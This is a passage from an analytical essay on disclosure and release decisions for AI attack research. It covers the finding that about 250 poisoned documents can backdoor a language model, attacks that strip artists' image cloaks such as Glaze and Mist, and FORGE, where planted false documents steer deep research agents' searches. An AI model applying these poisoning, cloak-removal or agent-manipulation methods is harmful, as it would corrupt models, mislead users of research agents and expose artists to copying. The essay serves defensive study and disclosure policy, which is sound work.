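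The researchers warned Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and Wikimedia's own researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The suggested remedies were to copy articles in random order or to hold each copy back while editors removed vandalism. The paper does not report whether Wikipedia adopted either.

This disclosure was practical because of conditions that other researchers can check for in their own cases. Each dataset had maintainers whom the researchers could contact. The fix took little work, and an altered file fails the check whatever it contains, so nobody had to agree on what counts as poison. Most downloads went through a single program, and the researchers wrote the new code for it themselves. Reviewers complained that the attack succeeded only where standard protections were missing. Whatever this implies about the paper's originality, it helped disclosure,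 because the researchers could ask maintainers to adopt protections that already existed.

Even so, the fix had drawbacks. A hash check also rejects pictures that have only been resized. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also need a trusted original to compare with, which Common Crawl does not have, and they could not help anyone who had already trained on a poisoned copy.

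### Anthropic's reasons for publishing the 250-document result

Researchers had no comparable list of maintainers to warn about the 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. The finding concerned everyone who pretrains models on web text, and dataset hashes would not have fixed the problem. An embargo on the details would also have achieved little, because the main result was the number of documents needed.

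Anthropic acknowledged that publication might encourage attackers but expected it to help defenders more. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the finished model. It also did not want defenders to be caught off guard by an attack they had thought impossible. It argued that attackers would gain less because their main obstacle was access to training sets, and anyone certain of getting one web page in could make that page longer.

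This in effect replies to Shevlane and Dafoe, since it classes poisoning with software flaws rather than master keys. Its point about attackers is the least convincing. Graf and colleagues' estimates suggest that planting 250 documents is far more practical than planting 100,000, so learning that 250 may be enough helps an attacker decide whether to try.

The argument about who moves first is better, but it assumes that the defender inspects the data and the model, which many defenders cannot do. A company that fine-tunes someone else's published model never sees the pretraining data. A university group may have only public filters. A hospital that buys a finished product sees neither the data nor the weights. Even a developer with full access may miss a backdoor.

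The attacker's disadvantage is also smaller than it seems. An attacker who knows which public filters a developer uses can test poisoned data against them before posting it. Web crawls are repeated, so an attacker who fails once can try again. If the poison gets through, a later inspection helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

The claim that publication favours defence probably holds for large AI companies and is doubtful for many smaller ones. Publication can still help smaller developers. Many had presumably assumed that a huge corpus dilutes a small amount of poisoned data, and they can now ask suppliers where their data came from or choose a supplier that checks it. Anthropic's decision to publish was reasonable for this result, which corrected a widespread mistake and demonstrated only a backdoor that produces gibberish. The case for publishing would be much weaker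 for a tested method of making an agent run an attacker's program. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those more freely than the attack. A researcher who says that publication favours defence should do this, and should make sure that developers without a security team can use the tools.

### Deciding whom to warn and how long to wait

The researcher should first list everyone who controls a step between the poisoned data and the person it could harm. The list may include website hosts, web archives, dataset maintainers, developers of download and curation software, companies that train models and sites that distribute weights. The researcher should then start with those whose action would protect the most others. In the web-scale study, the developer of one download program was more useful to warn than any single AI company.

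Telling everyone on the list in confidence is rarely wise. Google Project Zero usually declines to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A private warning to the five largest AI companies would also give them an advantage over smaller competitors that face the same attack.

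A better arrangement is to give the details to those who can build the fix and tell everyone else only that a problem exists. Willis (2025) describes a Project Zero trial along these lines. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team published the vendor, the product and the date the disclosure deadline would expire, so that companies relying on the product could prepare. A poisoning researcher could similarly announce a weakness in a named dataset. This works only if the announcement does not reveal the attack, so it would not suit a result like the 250-document one.

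Institutions for reporting flaws that affect many organisations are still developing. Security Magazine reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, updated its guidelines for such cases because earlier practice assumed one researcher was dealing with one vendor. For AI, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also proposes shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone affected, which would help a poisoning researcher most.

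*Policy Pulse* (2026) advises organisations that accept reports about AI to decide in advance whether they cover findings such as universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a model's safety measures across many kinds of request), who will assess them, and how long researchers should wait when a flaw affects every customer. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway goes further, calling for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency services to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. Hathaway writes about software, but the case for coordination is at least as good when a single poisoned corpus may feed models in many countries.

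The wait before publication should depend on what the recipients can do in that time. The periods below adapt software disclosure deadlines to AI training and are only a starting point.

| What the researcher has found | Who can act first | What they can do | Suggested wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in how a dataset reaches its users | Dataset maintainers, authors of download programs | Publish hashes, update the program | 30 to 90 days |
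| A poison that passes a public curation pipeline | The pipeline's maintainers, developers known to use it | Add a filter, search existing corpora | 30 to 90 days |
| A backdoor in a published model | The model's publisher, sites that host the weights | Withdraw the model, warn users | Up to 30 days |
| Poison that attackers are already spreading | Hosts, archives, developers | Remove it, leave it out of the next training run | About 7 days |
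| A general fact about how models learn | Nobody in particular | Correct their assumptions, work on defences | Brief notice or none |

The seven-day deadline matches the one Anthropic and Project Zero have used for software flaws under active attack. None of the periods is long enough for every affected company to retrain its models, since some would take many months and others would never do it. The deadline should give developers enough time for faster measures, such as going back to an older version or switching off the affected feature.

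A recipient may not reply, or may refuse to act. Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence. If the recipient has a record of threatening researchers, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests having a coordinator act as a neutral third party or pass on the report anonymously. Project Zero publishes when a vendor says it will not fix a flaw. That is fair to a large company, but a volunteer who maintains a dataset may refuse for lack of time, so the researcher should offer to write the fix before publishing.

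If nobody can fix the weakness, waiting protects people only if they can take other measures in the meantime, such as detecting the attack, avoiding the affected data or no longer using the model for sensitive work. If such measures exist, the researcher should publish them along with the finding, after a short private notice to those who need time to prepare. If the details would greatly help attackers but be useless to defenders, the case falls under Schneier's exception, and the researcher should publish only that the danger exists and give the details to a coordinator or a government body such as UK AISI. They should also set a date, perhaps six months ahead, to reconsider the decision. Without a date, this would repeat the open-ended secrecy that failed in software, and AI models are making it steadily more likely that somebody else will find the same attack.

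## Publishing a way to defeat a protective tool

Publishing an attack on an image cloak reverses the usual roles in disclosure, because the vulnerable product protects artists and the attack may help the people who copy them. Artists who rely on the cloak need to know that it is weak, but they can do little about the pictures they have already posted.

### Why the copyist has the advantage

An artist has to choose a cloak before knowing how anyone will train on the picture. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that the defender "has only one chance to protect the images". A copyist who has downloaded the picture can try several fine-tuning programs, clean the picture first, or keep it until someone publishes a better attack. An improved cloak protects only later uploads, because even if the artist replaces the old file,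 copies remain on the copyist's disk and perhaps in a web archive.

The toolmaker has to protect every style against every method, while a copyist needs only one method that works on one artist. The copyist can see at once whether an attempt has worked, but the artist usually can't, because checking a cloak means training a model on the cloaked picture.

Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, compares a broken cloak to broken encryption. Once somebody breaks a cipher, anyone who kept copies of the encrypted files can read them, even if everyone else has moved to a new cipher. A cloak arguably has the harder task, since people must still be able to see the picture clearly, so the file still contains what the copyist wants.

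### The 2024 attack on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Hönig, Rando, Carlini and a colleague (2024) tested three protective tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2025. They cloaked pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists at the strongest settings, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image model, on 18 pictures per artist. They used the cloaked pictures unaltered, and then tried each of four methods for getting round the cloak. Three of the methods only process the pictures beforehand, with publicly available software. The fourth also uses the inner workings of the image model, and had no clear advantage.

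Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared each resulting image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. They judged separately which image looked better and which fitted the artist's style better. Five raters judged each of ten prompts, so each artist's score is a share of 50 votes. The score would be about 50% if the cloak were useless, because raters could not tell the images apart, and near zero if it were perfect.

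| Tool | Score with the cloak left alone (quality / style) | Score after the most effective method (quality / style) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% |

The most effective method therefore removed most of the protection. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). This matters because Glaze's developers had objected that an earlier attack had little effect except on famous artists whose work the model had already been trained on.

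Glaze did worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original results implied a score of at most 10%. They think the gap probably comes from small differences between their fine-tuning program and the one Glaze's developers used, and an artist can't control which program a copyist picks.

Hönig and colleagues also claim that their best results were, on average, indistinguishable from copies of unprotected art. This claim is less secure because it assumes that the copyist tries all four methods and keeps the one the raters liked best for each prompt. That gave average scores of 51% to 62%, but using the raters' own votes to pick the best method inflates the scores. If the raters had tossed coins, taking the highest of four sets of five votes would have given an average of about 72%. The scores for single methods are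 better evidence, and they suggest that the cloaks still made the copies slightly worse, though not by enough to reassure many artists.

Results varied widely between artists, which the averages don't show. Against the most effective method, Glaze's quality scores ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for two historical ones. The cloaks held up best where the model had imitated the artist badly even from unprotected pictures.

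None of these scores came from artists. The researchers approached some, but most were reluctant to help show the limits of tools that protect them. A few agreed that the methods had worked on their own style. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions count because ordinary people buy art, and a copy that satisfies them can take business from an artist. That is reasonable for a cheap print, but an art director commissioning a book cover looks more closely and may notice lost brushwork that a rater missed. Careless raters would also push every score towards 50% and make the cloaks look weaker than they are. But the researchers screened out poor answers, and the low scores for untouched cloaks show that the raters could see a large difference.

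### How quickly to publish

The researchers told the toolmakers about the attack before publishing. By then Glaze 2.0 was out, and Mist's developers pointed to a new version of their own tool. The researchers tested both on one artist's pictures and found them no more resistant than the earlier versions. The artist's style is cartoon, which Glaze's developers consider especially hard to protect. Glaze's developers then released Glaze 2.1, with what they described as short-term changes to counter the attack.

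Carlini writes that the researchers sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors but saw no reason to wait for a patch. With each day of delay, more artists might post pictures under a cloak that had already failed. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what's next* reports that demand for Glaze was surging that June, so the number was probably large.

Carlini's general rule is to give developers time if they can fix a flaw and to publish quickly if they can't. One of Carlini's own cases suggests that it also matters whether users can act on a warning. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw that would have let an attacker change other students' enrolment, and kept quiet about it for four years. The people who had built the system had left, so a repair would have taken a long time, and students had to use the system, so a public warning would have helped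 only attackers. Artists who are warned can stop relying on the cloak, post fewer pictures or put their work behind a login page, though they may lose customers. This is a good reason to warn them quickly, but not necessarily to give copyists a finished program at the same time.

### Whether a weak cloak is worse than none

Hönig and colleagues worry most that cloaks give artists a false sense of security. An artist who trusts a cloak may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and may then be easier to copy than a cautious artist with no tool. The cloak also makes the posted pictures look slightly worse.

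In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for their testing and early notice, and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1, but disagreed about the implications. It argued that protection can be useful without being perfect, as virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are, and that because artists suffer harm every day, a tool can do a lot of good before it eventually fails. The team believes that most or all artists understand this and will cloak their pictures again when an update arrives. It added that the attack removes some of the artist's own detail along with the cloak, and that this damages faces, textured art and high-contrast work the most.

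Part of the reply answers a position that the researchers did not take. The team says the paper's key message is that nobody should develop or release protective tools that might be imperfect, and that imperfect protection is "worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues wrote that such tools "cannot reliably protect artists" and "may mislead artists", who could then be worse off than if they had been more careful. They asked for stricter testing and other kinds of protection, but did not say that people should stop building cloaks. The misreading is understandable, since they wrote in one heading that protections are "broken from day one, and cannot improve over time".

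Cloaking tools are only partly comparable to spam filters. An updated filter protects the same inbox from the next message, and one message that gets through usually does little harm. But an updated cloak can't protect copies that people already have, even if the owner cloaks the original picture again. A tool can still be worth having because it stops careless or unskilled copyists, even if a determined one gets past it.

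Whether a cloak reduces an artist's exposure depends on how much more they post because of it. Suppose the cloak stops a fraction s of the copyists who would otherwise succeed, and the artist posts n₀ pictures without it and n₁ with it. Exposure falls only if

n₁(1 − s) < n₀.

A cloak that stops half of copyists reduces an artist's exposure to copying unless the artist posts at least twice as many pictures. If the cloak stops only a tenth of them, posting about 11% more pictures cancels the benefit, and posting more than that increases exposure. The artist may still gain overall, because extra pictures bring in customers. Both sides could be right about different artists, but neither offers evidence of how artists change what they post.

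Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* reports that the illustrator Mignon Zakuga uses Glaze and Nightshade on every new piece, although this can take hours and the changes are sometimes visible. "It's the best solution we have now," Zakuga says. This fits the Glaze team's view of artists, but Zakuga was an early tester of both tools and probably knows more about their limits than most users.

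Toolmakers can reduce false security by being candid about their tools' limits. The Glaze team states on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art that Glaze once protected. The same page also assures artists that simple edits to a picture do not break the cloak, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 attack. In July 2026, the site's list of known attacks still had only two entries and omitted the best-known attack of 2025.

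### LightShed and the cost of wide release

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented that attack, *LightShed*, at the USENIX Security conference as a way to recognise cloaked pictures and remove the cloak. They trained it on examples made with the freely available protective tools, so that it learned the traces each tool leaves. In their tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones.

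The lack of false alarms matters to anyone sorting a web-scale dataset. If one picture in 10,000 carried Nightshade, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pictures would flag about ten clean ones for every poisoned one. A developer with a reliable detector could leave the poisoned pictures out, as many artists want, or try to clean them and train on them anyway.

The evidence for removal is weaker than the evidence for detection. Pleimling and colleagues paid raters to compare images from models trained on unprotected pictures with images from models trained on pictures that LightShed had cleaned of Mist. The raters preferred the images from models trained on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. The test used cat photographs and did not include Glaze or Nightshade.

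LightShed's developers present it as a warning. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Foerster said in a University of Cambridge announcement. In the same announcement, a colleague called the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, which summarises a report in The Register, quotes the team as following "strict responsible disclosure protocols". Toolmakers can learn from the result. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes from LightShed's success that existing cloaks leave regular patterns, and takes this as a reason to try less regular ones.

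However, the way LightShed was trained is a problem for every toolmaker. To learn a cloak's traces, an attacker needs many pictures in both cloaked and uncloaked versions. Anyone who can run the tool can make as many such pairs as they like from their own pictures. Keeping the code closed, as Glaze's developers do, does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the program's output. Hönig and colleagues also tested Glaze using only its public Windows program.

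People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. A toolmaker who wants to reach that many artists cannot keep out everyone who wants to copy their work, and tighter access would also exclude some artists. Wide release can therefore help attackers defeat the tool, because they can run it on images and collect pairs of original and cloaked versions. Developers should test a cloak against an attacker who already has such pairs before telling artists to rely on it.

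### Newer attacks and protections

By 2026, defeating image protections no longer required a specialised attack. Pleimling and colleagues found that ordinary image-editing models, given a short plain-language instruction, could weaken or remove protections in eight case studies. In one, they trained a model to imitate Van Gogh from 19 pictures protected with Mist. With the protection intact, an automatic classifier put the right style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the results. An earlier specialised attack raised this to 48.2%, and an off-the-shelf editing model raised it to 74.6%. Van Gogh is an easy target because image models were trained on so much of his work.

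One protection for photographs of faces, redesigned to account for the cleaning step, protected only about three of 17 pictures. More capable editing models generally removed more of the protection, so a picture that an artist posts today will probably face stronger attacks as models improve.

Researchers also continue to develop protective tools. *VOID* (2026) reports much better results than Glaze or Mist, but these come from its developers' own tests. The 2024 study showed how far such results can fall when someone else chooses the training program.

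Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, respond more directly to the problem of false security. They tested six cloaking methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks and found that the same cloak protects some artworks far better than others. Their tool, PATINA, briefly tests one cloak, predicts how well each of the others would work, and chooses the weakest one that should be enough. If it predicts that none will be enough, it warns the artist before they post the picture.

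The passing score was the level at which human raters judged about half of the copies to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. Even the best single cloak at full strength got only about half of the artworks past this score against the most effective method from the 2024 study. By one measure of style, 33% of the artworks that PATINA had warned about passed, compared with 74% of the others.

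The warning is therefore useful, but protection also failed for about a quarter of the artworks that received no warning. PATINA cannot predict how a cloak will fare against methods not yet invented. The tests relied on automatic scores and mainly on an image model from 2022, and they did not include Glaze. Still, PATINA begins to give artists a way to check how vulnerable they are, which Hönig and colleagues had complained was missing.

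### What a good disclosure requires

Researchers who defeat a protective tool should tell its makers before publishing, and should share the attack itself as well as a draft of the paper. The Glaze team first tested the 2024 attack with its own version of the method. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team found that it produced better images than its own version had, and added the new results to its public reply. Otherwise, the team might have kept telling artists that the attack damaged images more than it did. Talking to the Glaze team also helped Hönig and colleagues find out why their results differed from the published ones.

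A few weeks' notice to the toolmaker before publishing should usually be enough. The 30 to 90 days that suit a gap in a dataset are too long here, because a later update can't protect the pictures that artists post in the meantime. The researcher should wait longer only if the toolmaker is close to releasing a version that withstands the attack.

Artists need a short notice in plain language, separate from the paper. It should name the tools and versions the researchers tested, describe the styles most at risk, and explain that a new cloak cannot protect copies people have already taken. It should not exaggerate. An illustrator who read only the 2024 abstract would learn that "all existing protections can be easily bypassed", but not that the results varied widely from artist to artist. The notice should also describe the alternatives and their drawbacks. Scientific American mentions login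 pages, which shrink an artist's audience, and software that blocks scrapers, which does not always stop large operations. Toolmakers are in the best position to deliver the notice. Glaze already contacts its developers' servers to check for updates, so it could presumably show a warning at the same time.

In their tests, Hönig and colleagues displayed contemporary work only with permission and kept the other contemporary artists anonymous. But an artist may object to anyone training a model to imitate them, even for a test, so researchers should ask artists before training on their work, or use pictures old enough to be out of copyright.

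Code that removes cloaks needs the most caution, because a finished program would help the unskilled copyists whom a weak cloak still stops. Foerster and colleagues share the LightShed code only on request and only for research. Pleimling and colleagues notified the creators of the six schemes they had attacked, then published their code for everyone. Both choices are defensible. The Pleimling code uses an off-the-shelf editing model that any copyist can already get, so withholding it would protect almost nobody. Building LightShed required a large set of examples and a specially trained model, and releasing the finished version would spare copyists that work. Researchers who have built something similar can support their claims with sample images, ratings and a full account of the tests. They can limit the working program to toolmakers and to other researchers who want to check the result.

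## Choosing what to release: paper, code, data or a running service

A research project can produce a finding, a method, a working program such as one that removes image cloaks, poisoned data and a running server, and the researcher can publish, restrict or withhold each separately. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) make a similar point about AI systems in general. They describe openness as "neither all or nothing nor inherently good or evil" and want people to decide it component by component.

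### What each release gives away

| Release | What defenders and users gain | What an attacker saves | Can the researcher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding alone | Developers learn that the danger exists, but nobody can check the claim | The time needed to find out whether the attack is worth trying | No |
| The full method | Other researchers can check it and work on defences | Most of the invention, but not the building and tuning | No |
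| Source code | Anyone can test the exact tool, repair it or improve it | Building and tuning; changing the tool also becomes easy | Hardly, since copies spread |
| A closed program | Users get protection without expertise; testers see only what comes out | The work of making samples of its output | Only from new users |
| Poisoned data | Developers can test their filters on the real material | Making the poison, if its target happens to suit them | No, and it may enter a training corpus by accident |
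| A hosted service | Users need no powerful computer, but must upload their files | Making samples, up to whatever limit the operator sets | Yes, but altered files remain in circulation |
| Access on request | Approved researchers can repeat the tests | Little, unless the approval process fails or a copy leaks | Only from people who do not have it yet |

A hosted service here means one that alters a file and returns it to its owner. A service that poisons files is riskier because those files can end up in training sets. A researcher can shut the service down, but this doesn't remove the files that crawlers have already collected.

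These choices also depend on each other. Once a paper has fully described a method, releasing the code saves an attacker only the work of implementing it, so the researcher needs to know how much work that is.

### Glaze's closed code

The Glaze team gives the program away but has not published its source code. The team explains on its website that it kept the code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed to beat one particular defence. The program runs on the artist's own computer without a network connection and never sends the team any art.

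The team released Glaze in March 2023 and soon learned that many artists work on phones or tablets and few own a powerful graphics card. In August it added WebGlaze, a free service funded by research grants that alters pictures on rented Amazon servers. Artists need an invitation, which the team will give to any human artist who does not use generative AI.

Glaze's desktop program protects the artist's privacy, but the team cannot recall copies people have downloaded. With WebGlaze, the team can change the method for everyone at once or close an account, but the artist has to send an unprotected picture to someone else's computer. Requiring invitations for WebGlaze can't do much to keep attackers away from Glaze, because anyone can download the desktop version.

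Critics of closed code cite a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The Glaze team similarly argues that its cloak is different for each picture and hard to undo without knowing exactly what changed. If so, publishing the code should do limited harm. But if the protection depends on hiding the code, it will last only until someone works out what the code does.

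The 2024 study by Hönig and colleagues allows a rough comparison of open and closed code, because the code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth was public and Glaze's was not. Glaze held up slightly better than either against the most effective attack, but the tools differ in many other ways, so closed code may not be the reason. The attack needed none of the tools' code. It was a small variation on a clean-up procedure that the Glaze team had already tested and described in its paper, so closing the code could not have hidden the idea. LightShed, another attack, learned from the tools' output.

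Closed code also made the study harder. Glaze's developers could not share their code, so Hönig and colleagues had to treat the Windows program, version 1.1.1, as a black box. They could see what it did to a picture but could not change one part at a time to find out why the protection failed. They could explain part of the gap between their results and the published ones because the Glaze team shared the fine-tuning script from its original tests. A toolmaker can therefore keep a program closed and still give testers much of what they need.

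Good access to a tool matters because no standard test can establish that it is secure. Carlini argues that the only attack that matters is one designed to break the specific defence. A toolmaker who makes such attacks harder to develop may discourage some copyists, but will probably also learn of weaknesses later, when more artists depend on the tool.

Keeping source code secret is easier to justify when the worry is that someone will modify the tool. A person with the source code can give a poison a new target or remove a safety limit, which takes more skill with only the finished program. Secrecy has little benefit for Glaze, because its paper explains how it works and the tool interferes with copying one artist at a time. The benefit could be much larger for a tool that already supplies several parts of a backdoor. In either case, the toolmaker can give the code to a few independent testers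 before release and let them publish what they find.

### FORGE's partial release

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on deep research agents, AI systems that split a question into subtasks, search the web in several rounds and write a long report. The attacker plants a set of false documents that appear to support each other. If the agent finds them early, it plans further searches around the false story and finds more of the planted documents. The false documents affect the agent's searches rather than its training, but the decision about what to release is the same.

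The researchers tested 25 questions, with five false documents per question competing against real search results. They measured the share of a report's claims that matched the false story, giving more weight to claims that shape how a reader understands the topic. The average was 26.4%. They also ran two older attacks on ten of the questions, where FORGE scored 38.5% and the better of the older attacks scored 23.0%. The paper therefore gives attackers a clearly better method than those already public.

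It also gives defenders a new method, which is to remind the agent of the original question whenever it plans another search. This cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. It also raised the reports' quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, so developers have a reason to adopt the defence even if they don't expect an attack. The defence is incomplete because an attacker could word the documents to match the original question closely.

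Pan and colleagues released the defence, the scoring code and summary results. They withheld the false documents, the scripts that generate them, and any tools for placing them where real agents would find them. They wanted defenders to be able to study the weakness while "limiting the marginal capability gain to adversaries". They disclosed the attack because people already use these agents in research and journalism, and nobody can develop countermeasures without knowing what the attack looks like.

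The appendix to Pan and colleagues' paper includes the three prompt templates they used to plan and write the false documents, along with the checklist for reviewing them. The templates are also in the accompanying GitHub repository, *FORGE* by yvepan. As Pan and colleagues point out, they have not packaged the templates into an automatic attack. But they made the documents by giving the templates to GPT-4.1 and having a person check the results. Much of what is missing is a script that passes text from one template to the next, which a programmer with a current coding model could write in an afternoon.

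The other withheld items would not help most attackers much either. The false documents support stories the researchers chose, so they are no use to someone spreading a different story. Tools for planting documents on the live web could be useful, since the hard part of a real attack may be getting past spam filters and ranking well in search results. But the team ran every test offline, so it is unclear whether it ever built such tools.

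Withholding the team's 125 persuasive articles protects other people, because the articles contain false claims and a public copy could end up in search results or a training corpus. But honest researchers need the private dataset to repeat the full experiments, and the repository's instructions don't explain how to request it. The team could have described how the articles reinforce each other, kept the exact prompts and the checklist out of the paper, and offered them, along with the dataset, to researchers whose identity and purpose it had checked.

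Despite the FORGE case, withholding code can still make a published method harder to reproduce. The Glaze team's own version of the 2024 attack, for example, worked less well than the original code. Papers often leave out settings and small fixes that took weeks to find.

Before deciding whether to release the code, a team can test how much protection withholding it would give. Someone outside the team can try to rebuild the tool offline from the draft paper, using an ordinary coding model, while the team records how long it takes. If the rebuild takes an afternoon, withholding the code will stop few attackers, and the more important decision is how much of the method to publish. If the attempt fails after several weeks, withholding the code gives substantial protection, at least until coding models improve.

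### The dispute over published attack tools

Security researchers have argued for more than a decade about offensive security tools, which are freely available programs or code that carry out part of an attack. Companies use them for penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) sets out both positions. Critics object that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say the tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession.

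Litvak, who worked at the Israeli security company Intezer, found very little evidence for either view and tried to gather some. Litvak compiled public tools in many configurations, recorded the patterns in the resulting code, and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), Litvak checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129, not 109, and neither article explains the difference.

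Attackers ranging from the state-linked group DarkHotel to the criminal operation TrickBot reused the tools. They most often took code for running a program inside another program's memory and software for controlling a computer remotely. Some pasted in code they did not understand, while more skilled groups adapted it. The group Turla used the popular Metasploit toolkit partly because the traces it left could have come from anyone.

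Two exceptions are more useful to a researcher deciding what to release, and both fit the idea of marginal uplift. Attackers rarely adopted tools that took a deep understanding to use, even powerful ones. They also had little interest in free tools for stealing passwords, which Litvak thought was because criminal forums offered better ones.

The study covered what Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* calls leading projects, so it cannot show what share of all published tools attackers adopt. A match shows that a group used some code, but not how much damage the group did with it or whether it would otherwise have written its own. The study also did not measure the benefits of publishing. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on these benefits was still missing, and had particular doubts about remote-control tools.

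Charging for a tool does not necessarily keep it from attackers. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports a count of the servers that attackers use to control infected computers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers, accounted for 1,441 of them and the free Metasploit for 1,122, together a quarter of the total. The researchers who did the count attributed this partly to the tools' graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which make them easier for inexperienced attackers to use.

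Defenders reply that they need the same published tools to prepare for new techniques and probe their own defences, an argument summarised in Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020). Attackers who reuse published code can also expose themselves. Intezer searched for one popular library and found many samples of tools from the hacking group Lazarus that other security products had almost entirely missed. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* also reports that security software often catches well-known tools, although attackers can alter them.

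This reply is weaker for data poisoning. Any company can hire someone to test its network, but most organisations that use AI models would have to leave the testing to their suppliers. Litvak's count would also be hard to repeat on private training data, so evidence that a release had caused harm might never appear.

Litvak advises researchers to make an attack tool complicated to use or, failing that, to build in odd values that detectors can recognise. The password tool Mimikatz, for example, forges login tickets that last ten years, which no ordinary system would issue. Making a program for illustrators complicated would defeat its purpose. A recognisable mark, like a public warning, could help someone copying the files find the altered ones and clean them.

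### What GitHub allows

Most researchers who release code put it on GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using the same flaws to break into servers worldwide, and that the removal drew widespread criticism.

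GitHub then asked its users to help it write clearer rules. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), published that April, it proposed to ban "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" that supports security research. Some users feared that the draft was still hostile to dual-use projects. In the final version, announced that June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits such projects, assumes that their owners mean well, and gives users a way to appeal.

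Under its current policy, GitHub forbids people to use the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. If people abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to that copy, usually by making visitors log in. It keeps such restrictions temporary where it can and does not try to remove every copy permanently. It recommends that owners describe any harmful content in a notice and give an address for complaints.

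GitHub's rules were not written with AI training in mind. A crawler tarpit might count as overconsumption of resources, although the website owner could reply that they never invited the crawler. Causing a model to learn something false does not clearly fit any of the listed harms. GitHub's permission is therefore not evidence that a release is safe, and researchers can't rely on GitHub to take down a release that turns out badly.

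GitHub's policy treats npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages with a single command, as a place for running code and not for research. Researchers can borrow this distinction by publishing source code for study without also publishing an installable package. This would not stop a skilled attacker, but ease of use seems to matter a great deal to less skilled ones.

### Three release plans for one tool

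Consider again the imaginary program that lets programmers poison their own code so that models trained on it get worse at programming. It has no trigger, but its way of getting past data curation could help someone plant a backdoor. Its developer is considering three plans:

- Open: publish the full method, the source code and an installable package.
- Closed: publish the full method and a free program without its source code, which only approved testers receive.
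- Hosted: publish the finding and the test results but not the key steps, and run a server that alters code for people who can show that they own it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 programmers would use the open version. The closed version would get 8,000 users, because some programmers won't let a program they can't inspect run on their code. The server would get 2,000, because many aren't allowed to upload their employer's code. Each user values the protection at $50, and the server costs $40,000 to run.

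Suppose also that the worst plausible attack would do $1 billion of damage, and that the open plan raises the chance of it by 1 in 1,000. The closed plan might raise the chance by 1 in 10,000 if the tool is hard to rebuild from the paper alone, or by 9 in 10,000, nearly as much as the open plan, if it is easy. The hosted plan keeps the key steps out of the paper, so it might raise the chance by 1 in 50,000.

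| | Open | Closed | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to programmers, less running costs | $500,000 | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected harm if the tool is hard to rebuild | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Net result | −$500,000 | +$300,000 | +$40,000 |
| Expected harm if the tool is easy to rebuild | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $20,000 |
| Net result | −$500,000 | −$500,000 | +$40,000 |

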